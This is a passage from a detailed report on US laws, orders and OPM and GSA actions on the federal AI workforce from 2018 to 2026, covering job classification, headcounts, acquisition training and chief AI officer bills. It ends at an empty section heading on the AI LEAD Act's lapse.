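# US legislation on the federal AI workforce, 2018 to 2026

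## How federal jobs are defined, and what the defense bills did about AI staff

Between 2018 and 2022, Congress passed several laws meant to give federal agencies staff who can build, buy and oversee artificial intelligence (AI). The AI in Government Act of 2020 ordered the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring and job-classification rules for the federal civil service, to define and count AI jobs. The AI Training Act of 2022 required training for the employees who buy technology. The AI LEAD Act of 2023, which never became law, would have put a chief AI officer in every agency. President Joe Biden pursued similar aims in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Donald Trump revoked in January 2025.

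Much of the remaining legislation is in the National Defense Authorization Acts (NDAAs), the yearly defense policy laws. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, so members often attach smaller bills that cannot get floor time. This is why defense law includes rules for civilian offices. Each NDAA is named for a fiscal year, which begins the previous October, and most become law in December, so the fiscal 2023 act dates from December 2022.

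### From a list of duties to a job

A federal job starts with a position description, in which a manager sets out the duties, the knowledge they require and how closely a supervisor will check the work. A classification specialist in the agency compares the description with standards that OPM publishes under chapter 51 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, then assigns the job an occupational series and a grade. A series is a numbered family of jobs with similar work and qualifications. For most white-collar jobs, the grade runs from GS-1 to GS-15 on the General Schedule, the main federal pay scale, and largely determines the salary.

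The agency can recruit only after that. It normally posts the vacancy on the USAJOBS website. Human resources staff screen the applications against the qualification standard for the series, rate the people who pass, apply veterans' preference and send the manager a short list. Special hiring authorities let agencies skip parts of this process. Under direct-hire authority, for example, OPM lets agencies hire for a shortage occupation without the usual ranking and veterans' preference. The Defense Department's Cyber Excepted Service takes a group of cyber jobs out of the competitive system.

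AI jobs can be hard to match to a single job series. If an agency wants someone to build a machine-learning model that forecasts floods, a specialist could reasonably class the job as computer science (series 1550), information technology management (2210), operations research (1515) or statistics (1530). The choice determines who may apply. The computer science series requires a degree with set coursework, including calculus, while the information technology series accepts experience in place of a degree. A self-taught engineer can therefore qualify if the job is classed as information technology but not if it is classed as computer science.

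A job's occupational series also limits what central personnel records can show about AI staff. Those records list each federal employee's series, grade and agency, but very little about their daily work. If four agencies hire four people for the same flood model under four different series, no query of the central records will group them together, and each series also covers thousands of employees who never work with AI. An accurate count therefore requires asking every agency. Recruiting is also harder, because applicants search by title and series, and few machine-learning engineers think to look under "operations research analyst". OPM commonly grants direct-hire authority and special pay rates by series and grade as well, so a request covering only AI staff has no obvious code to use.

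### Statutes, bills, orders and memoranda

How long a remedy lasts depends on who made it. A bill is a proposal that lapses if the two-year Congress in which it was introduced ends without passing it. It becomes a statute when both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it, or when two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto, as they did for the fiscal 2021 NDAA. A statute stays in force until Congress changes it, a court strikes it down or it reaches its expiry date (its "sunset").

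A president can issue an executive order alone, within the powers granted by the Constitution and existing statutes, and a successor can revoke it by signing another. A memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding management guidance to agencies, is even easier to replace, because it takes only a new memorandum.

Some memoranda are required by statute. Section 104 of the AI in Government Act, printed in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Public Buildings, Property, and Works* title, gave OMB 270 days to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI and requires updates every two years for a decade. OMB issued its memorandum in March 2024, about two and a half years after the deadline, and replaced it in April 2025 under a new president. The contents changed, but the Act still required OMB to have such a memorandum.

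Agencies live under all of these at once. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits agencies for Congress, and GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists 94 current AI requirements with government-wide effect as of July 2025, drawn from laws, orders and guidance together. The main measures that bear on AI staff are these:

| Date | Measure | Kind | What it has to do with AI staff | Reach |
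|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 Aug 2018 | Fiscal 2019 NDAA | Statute | Definition of AI; National Security Commission on AI | Coordination duties: Defense Department only |
| 20 Dec 2019 | Fiscal 2020 NDAA | Statute | AI education strategy for service members | Defense Department only |
| 27 Dec 2020 | AI in Government Act | Statute | AI job definitions, count and forecast | Government-wide |
| 1 Jan 2021 | Fiscal 2021 NDAA | Statute | National AI Initiative; AI training for human resources staff | Initiative: government-wide; training: Defense Department only |
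| 27 Dec 2021 | Fiscal 2022 NDAA | Statute | Job series for software and data work | Government-wide, through OPM |
| 17 Oct 2022 | AI Training Act | Statute | Training for staff who buy technology | Executive agencies |
| 23 Dec 2022 | Advancing American AI Act, in the fiscal 2023 NDAA | Statute | Use-case inventories; training review at Homeland Security | Agencies outside the intelligence community; inventories also exempt the Defense Department |
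| July 2023 | AI LEAD Act | Bill | Chief AI officers | None: died in January 2025 |
| 30 Oct 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Executive order | AI hiring and training drive | Executive branch, until 20 January 2025 |
| 28 Mar 2024 | OMB memorandum M-24-10 | Memorandum | Chief AI officers and AI governance | Agencies, until 3 April 2025 |
| 3 Apr 2025 | OMB memorandum M-25-21 | Memorandum | Successor to M-24-10 | Agencies |
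| 18 Dec 2025 | Fiscal 2026 NDAA | Statute | AI security training | Defense Department only |
| Pending | Fiscal 2027 NDAA | Bill | AI's effect on military skills (Senate version) | Defense Department only |

### The definition everyone borrows

Section 238 of the fiscal 2019 defense act mostly concerns the Pentagon's internal management of AI. It ordered the Secretary of Defense to coordinate the department's AI projects and to name a senior official responsible for them. Its lasting contribution is subsection (g), a five-part definition of artificial intelligence under which a technology has to meet only one part to count as AI.

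The first part covers systems that perform tasks under varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight, or that learn from experience and improve when given new data. The second covers systems that solve tasks requiring human-like perception, planning, learning, communication or physical action. The third covers systems designed to think or act like a human, including neural networks. The fourth covers sets of techniques, including machine learning, designed to approximate a cognitive task. The fifth covers systems designed to act rationally, such as software agents or robots that pursue goals.

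Congress reused this wording by cross-reference. As printed in the U.S. Code, both the AI in Government Act and the Advancing American AI Act give AI "the meaning given the term in section 238(g)". This keeps the statutes consistent, but the definition is very broad for anyone who has to count AI staff. A statistician who fits a forecasting model, for example, is arguably using a technique that approximates a cognitive task. The definition also describes a technology rather than jobs, so it doesn't specify how much of a person's work must involve AI for the position to count as an AI position. The AI in Government Act partly addresses this by referring to positions whose "primary duties" relate to AI.

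The National AI Initiative Act, passed in the fiscal 2021 NDAA, added a second definition of AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. Executive Order 14110 adopted that definition, but OMB's March 2024 memorandum carrying out much of the order went back to the one in section 238(g). The two overlap heavily, and the difference is harmless for most purposes. It matters more for a headcount, because a borderline analyst's work can count as AI under only one of them.

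### The commission and its proposals

Section 1051 of the fiscal 2019 act also created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary 15-member body chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Its remit was national security, but its findings also apply to civilian agencies. In its *Interim Report* (2019), the commission found that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies were failing to use their existing technical talent because they had no good way to identify AI skills among their staff, which is how the classification problem appears within an agency. In its *Final Report* (2021), the commission considered the shortage of people the government's most conspicuous weakness in AI, ahead of money or equipment.

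The commission's larger proposals required new institutions. A Digital Service Academy would be a degree-granting university whose graduates would owe the government five years of civilian work. A reserve corps would bring in private-sector technologists for at least 38 days a year. The smaller proposals would change personnel rules, above all by creating career fields in which civil servants could specialize in software, data science and AI without moving into management or leaving government.

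Congress passed the smaller measures much more easily. The fiscal 2021 NDAA ordered the Defense Department to train its human resources staff in software development, data science and AI as they relate to human resources work. The rationale was that a recruiter who cannot tell a data engineer from a help-desk technician will not hire the right person. The fiscal 2022 NDAA then directed OPM to create or update occupational series for software development, software engineering, data science and data management. This order affected agencies beyond the Defense Department because OPM's series apply across the civil service. It did not cover AI, because Congress had already given OPM that task a year earlier in the AI in Government Act.

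Neither the academy nor the reserve corps was in the fiscal 2022 act, and the commission closed in October 2021.

### The National AI Initiative Act

Division E of the fiscal 2021 NDAA is the broadest of these measures but one of the least detailed on federal staffing. It sets up a coordinating office in the White House science office, a committee of agency representatives and an outside advisory committee, according to AGORA's *National AI Initiative Act* (2021), an unofficial copy of the text in a database of AI laws. The agency committee had two years to write a strategic plan and must update it at least every three years. The plan must cover how agencies will coordinate federal education and workforce training in AI. The initiative ends after ten years, at the start of 2031.

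The word "workforce" appears often in the act and nearly always means American workers in general. One of its stated purposes is to prepare "the present and future United States workforce" for AI across the economy. The act also required the National Science Foundation to commission a study from the National Academies, due within two years, on AI's effects on employment "across sectors". The provisions that create the office and the committees do not create a job series or set a hiring target, and the office may rely partly on staff on loan from other agencies.

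Congress passed the AI in Government Act as Division U of the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2021, a spending law that President Trump signed on 27 December 2020. People often mistake it for part of the fiscal 2021 defense act, which became law five days later over his veto. The mistake is easy to make because the AI in Government Act takes its definition from one NDAA and a later NDAA builds on its guidance.

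### The Advancing American AI Act

That later law is the fiscal 2023 NDAA, which contains the Advancing American AI Act as sections 7221 to 7228. The act directs OMB to consider the commission's recommended practices when it writes the guidance that the AI in Government Act requires. Its best-known provision gave OMB 60 days to require every agency to list its current and planned uses of AI, share the list with other agencies and publish it as far as law and policy allow. President Trump had already ordered such lists in Executive Order 13960 of December 2020. Because Congress wrote the requirement into statute, a later president cannot revoke it by executive order while the provision is in force.

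An inventory of AI uses is a useful supplement to a count of AI staff, but a poor substitute for one. It can show that an agency runs 40 AI systems, but not how many employees understand them, and the act does not require agencies to report that number. The inventories also have gaps. Although the inventory section is part of a defense law, it applies to civilian agencies and exempts the Defense Department. The intelligence community is exempt from the whole act.

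The act's direct provisions on staff mostly concern the Department of Homeland Security. The department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, had 180 days to identify the training and investment that the office's employees need to keep up with AI systems, good practice in auditing them, and the office's own use of AI in audits and investigations. The department's privacy and civil rights officers had to report to Congress on any extra staff or money they would need to carry out new policies on buying and using AI. Neither provision funds the needs it requires these officials to identify.

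Elsewhere, the act leans toward needing fewer specialists. It orders four pilot projects using commercial AI products, with one stated aim being to take advantage of technologies that "do not require extensive staff or training to build". This is a reasonable way for an agency with no engineers to start using AI, but it does little to help the agency judge later whether the product works, which is the gap the AI Training Act was meant to fill.

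Much of this is temporary. The pilots and OMB's separate duty to develop protections for AI contracts expire on 23 December 2027. The inventory requirement began in early 2023 and lasts five years. Unless Congress renews it, only orders and memoranda will require the inventories after that.

### The fiscal 2026 act and the bill for 2027

Since then, the AI workforce provisions in the defense bills have narrowed to the Defense Department. The government technology news outlet MeriTalk reported in December 2025 that the compromise text of the fiscal 2026 act requires a Pentagon-wide policy on the secure use of AI and machine learning, including training to help the defense workforce recognize and reduce vulnerabilities specific to these systems. The text left out a renewal of the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for technology projects in civilian agencies. President Trump signed the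 act that month as Public Law 119-60.

The Senate's defense bill for fiscal 2027 would require an assessment, with a senior official in charge, of whether Defense Department personnel are losing essential military skills because they use AI, according to a summary from the Senate Armed Services Committee. In 2018, the concern was that too few people in government understood AI. The Senate bill would also set a two-year probationary period for the Cyber Excepted Service and make it easier to move between that service and ordinary civil service posts. The House version includes a Defense Department program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, MeriTalk reported.

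Neither version is law. On 14 July 2026, Senate Democrats blocked debate on their chamber's bill, citing the war with Iran. The House passed its own bill on 22 July, largely along party lines. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) gives the vote as 216 to 212, while MeriTalk gives it as 219 to 206. On 3 December, Senate Majority Leader John Thune filed a motion to advance a shell bill that could carry both the defense act and stopgap government funding (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). Current funding runs out on 11 December.

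## The case for defining and counting AI jobs first

The defense acts defined AI but not AI jobs. Congress gave OPM the task of defining those jobs in section 105 of the AI in Government Act. The section rests on the view that agencies cannot recruit or plan for a workforce that nobody has defined. Managers need an agreed list of skills to test for, and Congress needs a count before it can tell whether an agency is short by ten people or a thousand. On this view, OPM should identify the skills first, then set the job category, then produce the count and the forecast, and hiring drives should build on the results.

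The main drawback is that OPM can take years to study an occupation, and AI changes a great deal in that time. The last deadline in section 105 was 27 June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A definition and a five-year forecast finished on time would probably have missed much of the demand that followed.

### From the first bill to the statute

Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, introduced the first AI in Government Act in September 2018, but it expired when that Congress ended. In May 2019, Schatz led a new version in the Senate, and Rep. Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, introduced one in the House with Mark Meadows, a North Carolina Republican.

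The House debated the bill on 14 September 2020 under a procedure for uncontroversial measures, which limits debate to 40 minutes and requires a two-thirds majority. Only three members spoke, according to the Congressional Record's *AI in Government Act of 2020* (2020). McNerney said the bill would help the government attract AI talent "by establishing a new occupational series for AI experts". Michael Cloud, the Texas Republican who managed his party's time, stressed savings, citing an estimate by the consulting firm Deloitte that automation could free up to 1.2 billion hours of federal labor. He did not mention the series. The House passed the bill without a recorded vote.

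The Senate did not vote on it separately. It became law on 27 December 2020 as part of the year-end spending act, with the workforce section worded exactly as the House had passed it.

McNerney's description went further than the statute. AGORA's unofficial copy, *AI in Government Act of 2020* (2020), shows that OPM may either establish a new series or "update and improve" an existing one. The series is for positions whose "primary duties" relate to AI, while the headcount covers the wider group of "positions related to artificial intelligence". OPM has to make the count only "to the extent appropriate", and has to base its forecasts on that count.

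OPM must send Congress a plan for the work, but the section does not require it to publish or repeat the count or the forecasts. The section also provides no money for the work and sets no penalty for missing a deadline.

### What OPM delivered

OPM missed every deadline:

| Duty | Due | What OPM delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for Congress | 26 April 2021 | Plan sent in December 2021 |
| Key skills and competencies | 27 June 2022 | List on 6 July 2023; validated model on 29 April 2024 |
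| New or updated occupational series | 27 June 2022 | Classification guidance and an optional "(Artificial Intelligence)" title on 29 April 2024 |
| Estimate of AI staff by agency | 27 June 2022 | Complete by February 2024, according to OPM |
| 2-year and 5-year forecasts | 27 June 2022 | Complete by February 2024, according to OPM |

The July 2023 list contained 43 general and 14 technical competencies, according to Hinton's *The Artificial Intelligence Classification Policy and Talent Acquisition Guidance* (2024), which OPM issued in April 2024. Federal News Network's *OPM takes first step to identify what federal employees need to know* reported 44 general ones at the time. Most professional jobs need the general competencies, such as problem solving and interpersonal skills. AI jobs differ from other jobs mainly in the technical ones, which include machine learning, modeling and simulation,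 and data extraction.

OPM drew up the list of AI competencies from research, surveys and focus groups. In February 2024 it surveyed federal employees who do AI work to check that their jobs required these competencies, and it issued the validated list in April. Agencies can use the list to write job announcements and test applicants, but they must first analyze each job to confirm which competencies apply.

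The numbers are harder to trace. Nextgov/FCW's *OPM pushes ahead on AI workforce policy, but key deliverables are overdue* (2024) reports that OPM said it had finished the estimate and the forecasts. Two months earlier, GAO had written that OPM had supplied no documents to show this. The April 2024 guidance repeats that both are complete and adds only that OPM handled them separately. By May 2024, GAO accepted that OPM had done the work.

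OPM does not appear to have published any of the figures. Neither its guidance nor GAO's public tracking page gives a government-wide total or a figure for any single agency. This complies with the letter of section 105 but defeats much of its purpose, because agencies can't compare their staffing with that of their peers and outsiders can't check the forecast against what happened. The lack of information extends beyond AI. The Partnership for Public Service's *How Congress Should Shape AI Implementation in Federal Agencies* (2026) found that Congress still gets too little information from agencies on hiring problems, occupations and talent gaps.

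### What outside reviewers found

Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford University were the first to check compliance systematically, in *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022) and *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023). They studied the AI in Government Act and two executive orders on AI from President Trump's first term. In the 2023 paper, they divided these into 45 requirements and searched public sources for evidence that agencies had carried out each one. They could verify fewer than 40 percent. They also looked for published inventories of AI uses at up to 220 agencies. Nearly half had none, including some that were demonstrably using machine learning.

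Their method could detect only what agencies had made public, so a low score partly reflects secrecy. GAO can also request internal documents and interview officials. In its December 2023 audit of 23 large civilian agencies, GAO compared their AI inventories with the official instructions and checked whether the agencies had met selected requirements from laws, orders and guidance.

Twenty of the agencies reported 1,241 current or planned uses of AI and listed 228 of them as in operation. Only five of the 20 inventories were complete. GAO found that the State Department later removed 15 entries after deciding that they were not AI. If agencies struggle to identify which of their systems are AI, they will probably find it at least as hard to identify their AI staff.

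GAO judged OPM on four requirements. OPM had met one, the plan for Congress, though about seven months late. It had partly met the main duties in section 105, because it had identified the skills but not finished the rest. It had not yet met two requirements from a 2020 executive order, which concerned using job rotation programs to spread AI expertise, but it completed both in February 2024. For section 105, GAO recommended that OPM create or update a series, make the estimate and prepare the forecasts. OPM agreed only in part.

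The audit left out the Defense Department, which GAO had covered in other recent reports. The department had a similar problem. It had identified some occupations that involve AI work but had not made anyone responsible for defining and identifying its AI workforce, according to FEDweek's account of a separate GAO report.

At a January 2024 hearing on the AI workforce, Rep. Nancy Mace, the South Carolina Republican who chaired the House Oversight Committee's technology subcommittee, criticized OPM for falling behind on the Act. In February, Ho praised OPM's recent steps to speed up AI hiring, but warned in comments to Nextgov/FCW that without a forecast and an occupational series, President Biden's "talent surge" could become a "talent blip". An agency might hire specialists quickly and then have no career path to keep them and no plan for replacing them.

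GAO's acceptance of the forecasts that May answered part of Ho's complaint, at least formally. The dispute over the series continued.

### A title instead of a series

OPM's study found AI work in 29 occupational series, in fields including accounting, medicine and engineering. Agencies most often used information technology management (2210), management and program analysis (0343) and data science (1560). OPM concluded that creating a new series or updating existing ones would limit agencies' flexibility. It kept AI staff in their existing series and gave agencies a common test for identifying them.

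Under the April 2024 guidance, a job involves AI work if it meets four conditions:

- The work fits OPM's definition, which centers on designing and developing systems that use techniques such as machine learning.
- The employee does it on a regular and continuous basis.
- It is a substantial part of the job, taking up at least 25 percent of the employee's time.
- The agency would require higher-level AI knowledge and skills when hiring for the job.

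These conditions separate people who build AI from people who use it. A budget analyst who drafts reports with a chatbot is still a budget analyst, because the job mainly requires knowledge of budgets. The distinction matters more now that ordinary office software includes AI features.

The definition is less clear about specialists who do not build anything. The guidance's list of AI roles includes a risk and ethics specialist, a foreign partnerships analyst and an attorney, none of whom would normally design a system. The guidance also misattributes the National AI Initiative Act's definition of AI to the AI in Government Act, which uses the one in section 238(g).

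The label has a stricter test. Agencies may add "(Artificial Intelligence)" or "(AI)" to an existing title only if the employee does AI work "the majority of the time", as Hinton wrote in the covering memo. The label does not change the series, and the standards for the existing occupation still determine the grade. One example in the guidance is an information technology specialist who develops AI applications. The classifier scores the job on nine factors, such as the knowledge required and the complexity of the work, and adds no extra points for AI as such. The total of 2,790 points makes the job a GS-12.

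The same person can meet one threshold but not the other. Suppose an information technology specialist works 40 hours a week and spends 12 of them, or 30 percent, building and maintaining a machine-learning model that flags suspicious benefit claims. The work fits the definition, recurs every week, and exceeds the 25 percent threshold of 10 hours. If the agency would require machine-learning skills when it next filled the position, all four conditions hold and the specialist does AI work. But the AI title requires a majority of the week, or more than 20 hours, so the job doesn't qualify for it. Someone searching staff lists for "(AI)" would miss this employee.

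The counting method can greatly change a headcount. A team of ten specialists, all of whom meet the other conditions, might include three who spend 60 percent of their time on AI, five who spend 30 percent and two who spend 10 percent. Counting titles gives three AI staff, the 25 percent test gives eight, and adding up the hours gives the equivalent of 3.5 full-time employees. A forecast that started from eight would be more than twice as high as one that started from three. OPM has not said publicly which method it used.

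Even the count of titles depends on each agency's choices, because the label is optional. Under the guidance, agencies should also leave such labels off jobs that involve more than two established specialties, so a specialist who combines software, databases and AI might have no label. One of the guidance's model job descriptions, for a data scientist who develops machine-learning algorithms, uses only the title "Data Scientist".

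### Whether the guidance satisfied the Act

OPM's best argument is that AI is often a method people use within another profession. An epidemiologist who builds models to track disease still needs to know epidemiology first. Moving that job into an AI series could subject it to the wrong qualification standard and change its pay. OPM told GAO that a single series was "not conducive to individual agency needs and missions". Agencies can add a label to AI jobs in any of the 29 series without waiting for OPM to rewrite a standard.

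OPM could also point out that faster hiring did not require a new series. When it authorized direct hiring for AI work in December 2023, it named existing occupations, including information technology specialists, computer scientists and program analysts, according to an OPM news release (2024). This weakens the claim that agencies must define AI jobs before they can recruit for them. It is a much weaker answer to the case for counting AI jobs, since those occupations also include many people who do no AI work.

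GAO bases its case on the text of the Act, which required OPM to establish an occupational series or update an existing one. OPM's guidance did neither, because it left every series unchanged. In May 2024, the month after OPM issued the guidance, GAO recorded that OPM had "not established nor updated the occupational series" and kept the recommendation open. In July 2023, OPM's own press secretary, Viet Tran, had described the duty in much the same way, saying that the Act meant "creating or improving job categories specifically for AI-related positions", Federal News Network reported.

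OPM had also created a series for data science, a similarly mixed field that draws on statistics, computer science and knowledge of a particular subject, and whose practitioners work across government. It did so under a different statute, the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018. Edwards (2021), in *OPM Asks Agencies to Implement Classification, Qualification Standard for Data Science Jobs*, reported that OPM had instructed agencies to start using the series. Statisticians and economists who work with data did not all have to move into it. An AI series could have worked the same way, covering people whose main job is AI and leaving the epidemiologist in an existing series. The Act's phrase "primary duties" suggests something close to this.

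GAO has the stronger case on the wording of the statute. OPM's concern about splitting up established professions is reasonable, but it applies mainly to forcing everyone into one new series, which the Act did not require. OPM could have met the requirement by adding AI duties and titles to the standard for series 2210 or 1560, then using the label for everyone else.

### The position since 2024

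GAO's recommendation page still lists the item as open, but its last dated entry is from May 2024. In the *Appendix* to its fiscal 2026 budget materials, which mentions events as late as December 2025, OPM says it has completed its corrective actions and is reporting them to GAO. It doesn't say what those actions were. OPM may have done more since 2024, or it may be maintaining that the guidance was enough.

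The strongest candidate for a real update is the new classification standard for series 2210, which OPM issued in April 2026 with revised titles and grading criteria (Kupor, 2026, *Issuance of the Competency Based Position Classification Standard*). Series 2210 was one of the three that agencies used most for AI work, so a standard that covered AI duties would come much closer to what GAO asked for. A separate AI series looks less likely because OPM is now trying to reduce the number of series, a plan Hinton described to agencies in *Modernization and Consolidation of Occupational Series*.

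The AI title remained in use after the administration that introduced it left office. In June 2026 the Office of Management and Budget advertised a GS-15 position with a salary of $169,279 to $197,200 in its listing *Supervisory Program Analyst (Artificial Intelligence)* (2026). Applicants searching for AI jobs could find that vacancy by its title, which is part of what McNerney wanted from a new series.

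Forecasting has returned in a broader form. OPM has told agencies to prepare staffing plans and detailed hiring forecasts for fiscal 2027, with an emphasis on technology workers, according to FedManager's *OPM Pushes Agencies to Prioritize Tech Hiring in New Workforce Planning Guidance*. President Trump required this by executive order, and in July 2026 OPM proposed a rule to make the plans annual. Each agency will prepare its own plan, so any government-wide total for AI staff will still depend on how consistently agencies identify them.

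## The case for training staff and naming a responsible official

Counting AI specialists matters less if agencies get most of their AI from companies, as Senator Gary Peters assumed they do. Peters, the Michigan Democrat who chaired the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee from 2021 until January 2025, thought that the employees who choose and manage these products need to know enough to judge them, and that each agency needs an official responsible for the results.

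Suppose an agency wants software to flag fraudulent benefit claims, and a vendor advertises 95 percent accuracy. If 200 of every 10,000 claims are fraudulent, a program that flagged nothing would be right 98 percent of the time. The vendor's product could catch 160 of the 200 fraudulent claims, wrongly flag 460 honest ones and still be 95 percent accurate. About three-quarters of the claims it flagged would be honest. A buyer with some training would ask about false alarms before signing the contract. If nobody asked, it isn't obvious whether the contracting officer, the benefits manager, the chief information officer or the vendor should answer for the mistake.

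Rob Portman, the Ohio Republican who sponsored the AI Training Act with Peters, argued for informed buyers on grounds of value, saying "we need to know that the AI we buy actually works". Peters put more weight on civil liberties, MeriTalk reported when the bill became law. Their committee's later report on a follow-up bill, the *AI Leadership Training Act* (2023), cited a warning from the National Security Commission on AI that agencies which leave all digital expertise to contractors will lose the ability to make good purchases without them. This warning supports hiring engineers at least as strongly as it supports training.

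### What the AI Training Act requires

The Senate passed the bill in December 2021 and the House in September 2022. President Biden signed it on 17 October 2022 as the *Artificial Intelligence Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act* (2022). It covers acquisition employees who manage programs, plan, engineer or test systems, handle contracts, run logistics or estimate costs. Agency heads can add anyone else they choose.

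The Act does not cover the Defense Department, which is the government's largest buyer, or the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that maintains the nuclear weapons stockpile. In the fiscal 2020 NDAA, Congress had already ordered a separate AI education strategy for service members.

OMB has to provide the training, in coordination with the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared services for agencies. The program must cover six topics:

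- the science behind AI, including how it works
- introductory concepts about the features of AI systems
- ways AI can benefit the federal government
- risks, including discrimination and threats to privacy
- ways to reduce those risks, including how to create and identify reliable, safe and trustworthy AI
- future trends, including those for national security and innovation

None of these is specifically about contracting, which is odd for a law aimed at buyers. A course could meet the requirement without explaining how to test a vendor's claims or what to put in a contract.

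OMB had to start the program by 17 October 2023 and must offer it at least once a year. It must also update the material at least every two years, measure how many covered employees take part, and collect participants' feedback. The Act encourages live sessions with outside experts but does not require them. These duties end on 17 October 2032.

The Act's requirements fall entirely on OMB. The Act does not require any employee to take the course or pass a test, and OMB does not have to report the results to Congress. The Act also provides no money.

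### What OMB and GSA delivered

The program started on time, unlike OPM's work on AI jobs. GSA and Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI ran free virtual sessions from 18 to 28 September 2023. *AI Training*, a notice on the website of the federal Chief Information Officers Council, told employees that the sessions would include technical content because the Act required it.

The 2024 series was larger and closer to the Act's purpose. It had 21 sessions in three tracks and ran from 4 September to 29 October. George Washington University Law School taught an acquisition track on buying AI and managing the risks. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy worked on a track for leaders, and Stanford worked on a technical track. Acquisition staff could count recordings of the 2023 sessions toward their continuing education.

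GSA has published registration figures but not attendance. During the 2024 series, GSA's *Empowering responsible AI* (2024) reported more than 12,000 registrants, 41 percent more than the year before, which implies about 8,500 in 2023. In December 2024, GSA reported a final total of more than 14,000 from nearly 200 government organizations, with an average satisfaction rating of 92 percent.

These are respectable numbers for voluntary webinars, but they don't measure how many buyers the program reached. Anyone with a .gov or .mil email address could register, including Defense Department employees, whom the Act doesn't cover. GSA did not publish a breakdown by track or occupation, or say what share of the covered workforce took part. Some people who register for a free webinar don't attend, and others leave early.

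The figures also do not show whether participants learned anything. The satisfaction rating records whether people liked the sessions. One participant in the acquisition track thought the material should be mandatory for all contracting officers, which is encouraging but does not measure learning. A better test would give buyers a sample vendor proposal before and after the course and compare how many problems they found. The Act does not require such a test. It requires OMB to measure participation and feedback, which is roughly what GSA's published figures cover.

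Less information about the program is public after 2024. GSA planned to let agencies load recorded modules into their own training systems from early 2025. That could satisfy the yearly duty, since the Act lets OMB "otherwise provide" a program, but it would spread attendance data across agencies. GSA does not appear to have published totals for 2025 or 2026. In October 2026, its *Events and training* page listed only a hackathon as upcoming and required a sign-in to view past events, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the program has had the update due every two years.

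GSA still teaches AI, though it does not present its course *Mastering agentic AI systems* as part of the AI Training Act program. The course covers AI that carries out tasks with some independence. Its second run began on 14 July 2026, with nine weekly one-hour sessions. Participants earn credit by staying for at least 50 minutes and submitting three short quizzes, but their answers don't have to be correct. Federal training can therefore lead to a certificate without evidence that participants learned anything.

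### Attempts to widen the training

Training contracting officers does not reach the managers who decide what to buy and how to use it. In May 2023, Peters and Mike Braun, an Indiana Republican, introduced the AI Leadership Training Act (S. 1564) to train those managers. OPM would have run a yearly program for supervisors and management officials in every executive agency, with no exemption for the Defense Department. The required content went further than the 2022 law's and included the ways AI can fail, the role of data, and federal rules on buying, testing and auditing AI.

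The committee approved the bill 9 to 1 on 17 May. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican and then the committee's senior minority member, cast the only vote against it, even though Peters had negotiated changes with him. The approved version gave OPM 18 months to start instead of 12. It added training on the dangers that government use of AI for censorship and surveillance poses to First and Fourth Amendment rights, and it let Congress demand the names of the organizations that developed the course.

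Nancy Mace proposed a cheaper bill in the House. Her AI Training Expansion Act (H.R. 4503) would have opened OMB's existing training program to managers. The House Oversight Committee approved it 39 to 2 in July 2023, according to ProPublica's *AI Training Expansion Act of 2023*. In *H.R. 4503, AI Training Expansion Act of 2023* (2023), the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill would cost $5 million through 2028. It had estimated $10 million for the Senate bill, because OPM would have had to build a program from scratch. Neither bill became law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

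Mace tried again on 5 June 2025 with the AI Training Extension Act (H.R. 3775). This version would move responsibility for the training from OMB to GSA and cover managers, supervisors and staff in data or technology positions as well as buyers. Agencies could add the material to training they already run. The bill contains no funding, according to the bill tracker PolicySoup's summary, *AI Training Extension Act of 2025*. The House sent it to the Oversight Committee the day Mace introduced it, and it has not moved since. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

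Giving GSA the lead would mostly recognize the work it has already been doing. The wider coverage would change more, but the bill would still give agencies no way to measure what anyone learned.

### The AI LEAD Act

Peters addressed the need for a responsible official, the other half of his argument, in the *AI Leadership To Enable Accountable Deployment Act*, or AI LEAD Act (S. 2293), of July 2023. The bill would have required nearly every executive agency to have a chief AI officer and created a council of the officers from the 24 largest agencies, chaired by the OMB director. It would also have required those 24 agencies to set up internal boards of senior officials and every agency to write an AI strategy.

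Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced an unrelated bill in September 2025 that is also called the AI LEAD Act. It deals with product liability for harm from AI systems.

Peters rewrote his own bill before the committee voted on it. The substitute kept the basic structure but set earlier deadlines and gave the officers more to do:

| | Introduced text | Committee substitute |
|---|---|---|
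| Naming the officer | No deadline | Within 45 days |
| Who could serve | Someone the agency hires or designates | A full-time employee where practicable; otherwise the agency must explain its choice to GAO |
| Telling Congress | Within one year | Within 60 days |
| Officer's duties | Promote AI, develop policy, plan for risks | Adds staffing and training needs, reviews of systems already in use, and uses the agency should avoid |
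| Council | Coordinates agencies and shares good practice | Also oversees compliance and, with OPM, monitors AI hiring, training and job classification |
| Agency boards | "Governance" boards with required members | "Coordination" boards with suggested members |
| Definition of AI | Section 238(g) | National AI Initiative Act |
| Expiry | 10 years after enactment | 90 days after an OMB directive due within five years |

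Both versions required the officers at the 24 largest agencies to rank above GS-15, high enough to deal with other executives. They would give "input" on budgets, help review AI purchases and have a "significant role" in management. The substitute also made them responsible for ensuring accountability when AI led to flawed or biased decisions, but only "in coordination with other responsible officials". Neither version expressly let an officer block a purchase or shut down a system, so in the benefits example, the agency would have known whom to call, but that person might not have had the power to stop the software.

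The new expiry clause was also oddly drafted, because the 90 days would run from the day OMB issued its directive. OMB could have ended the law early by issuing the directive early, and the law would never have expired if OMB never issued it.

### Paul's objections and the bill's lapse

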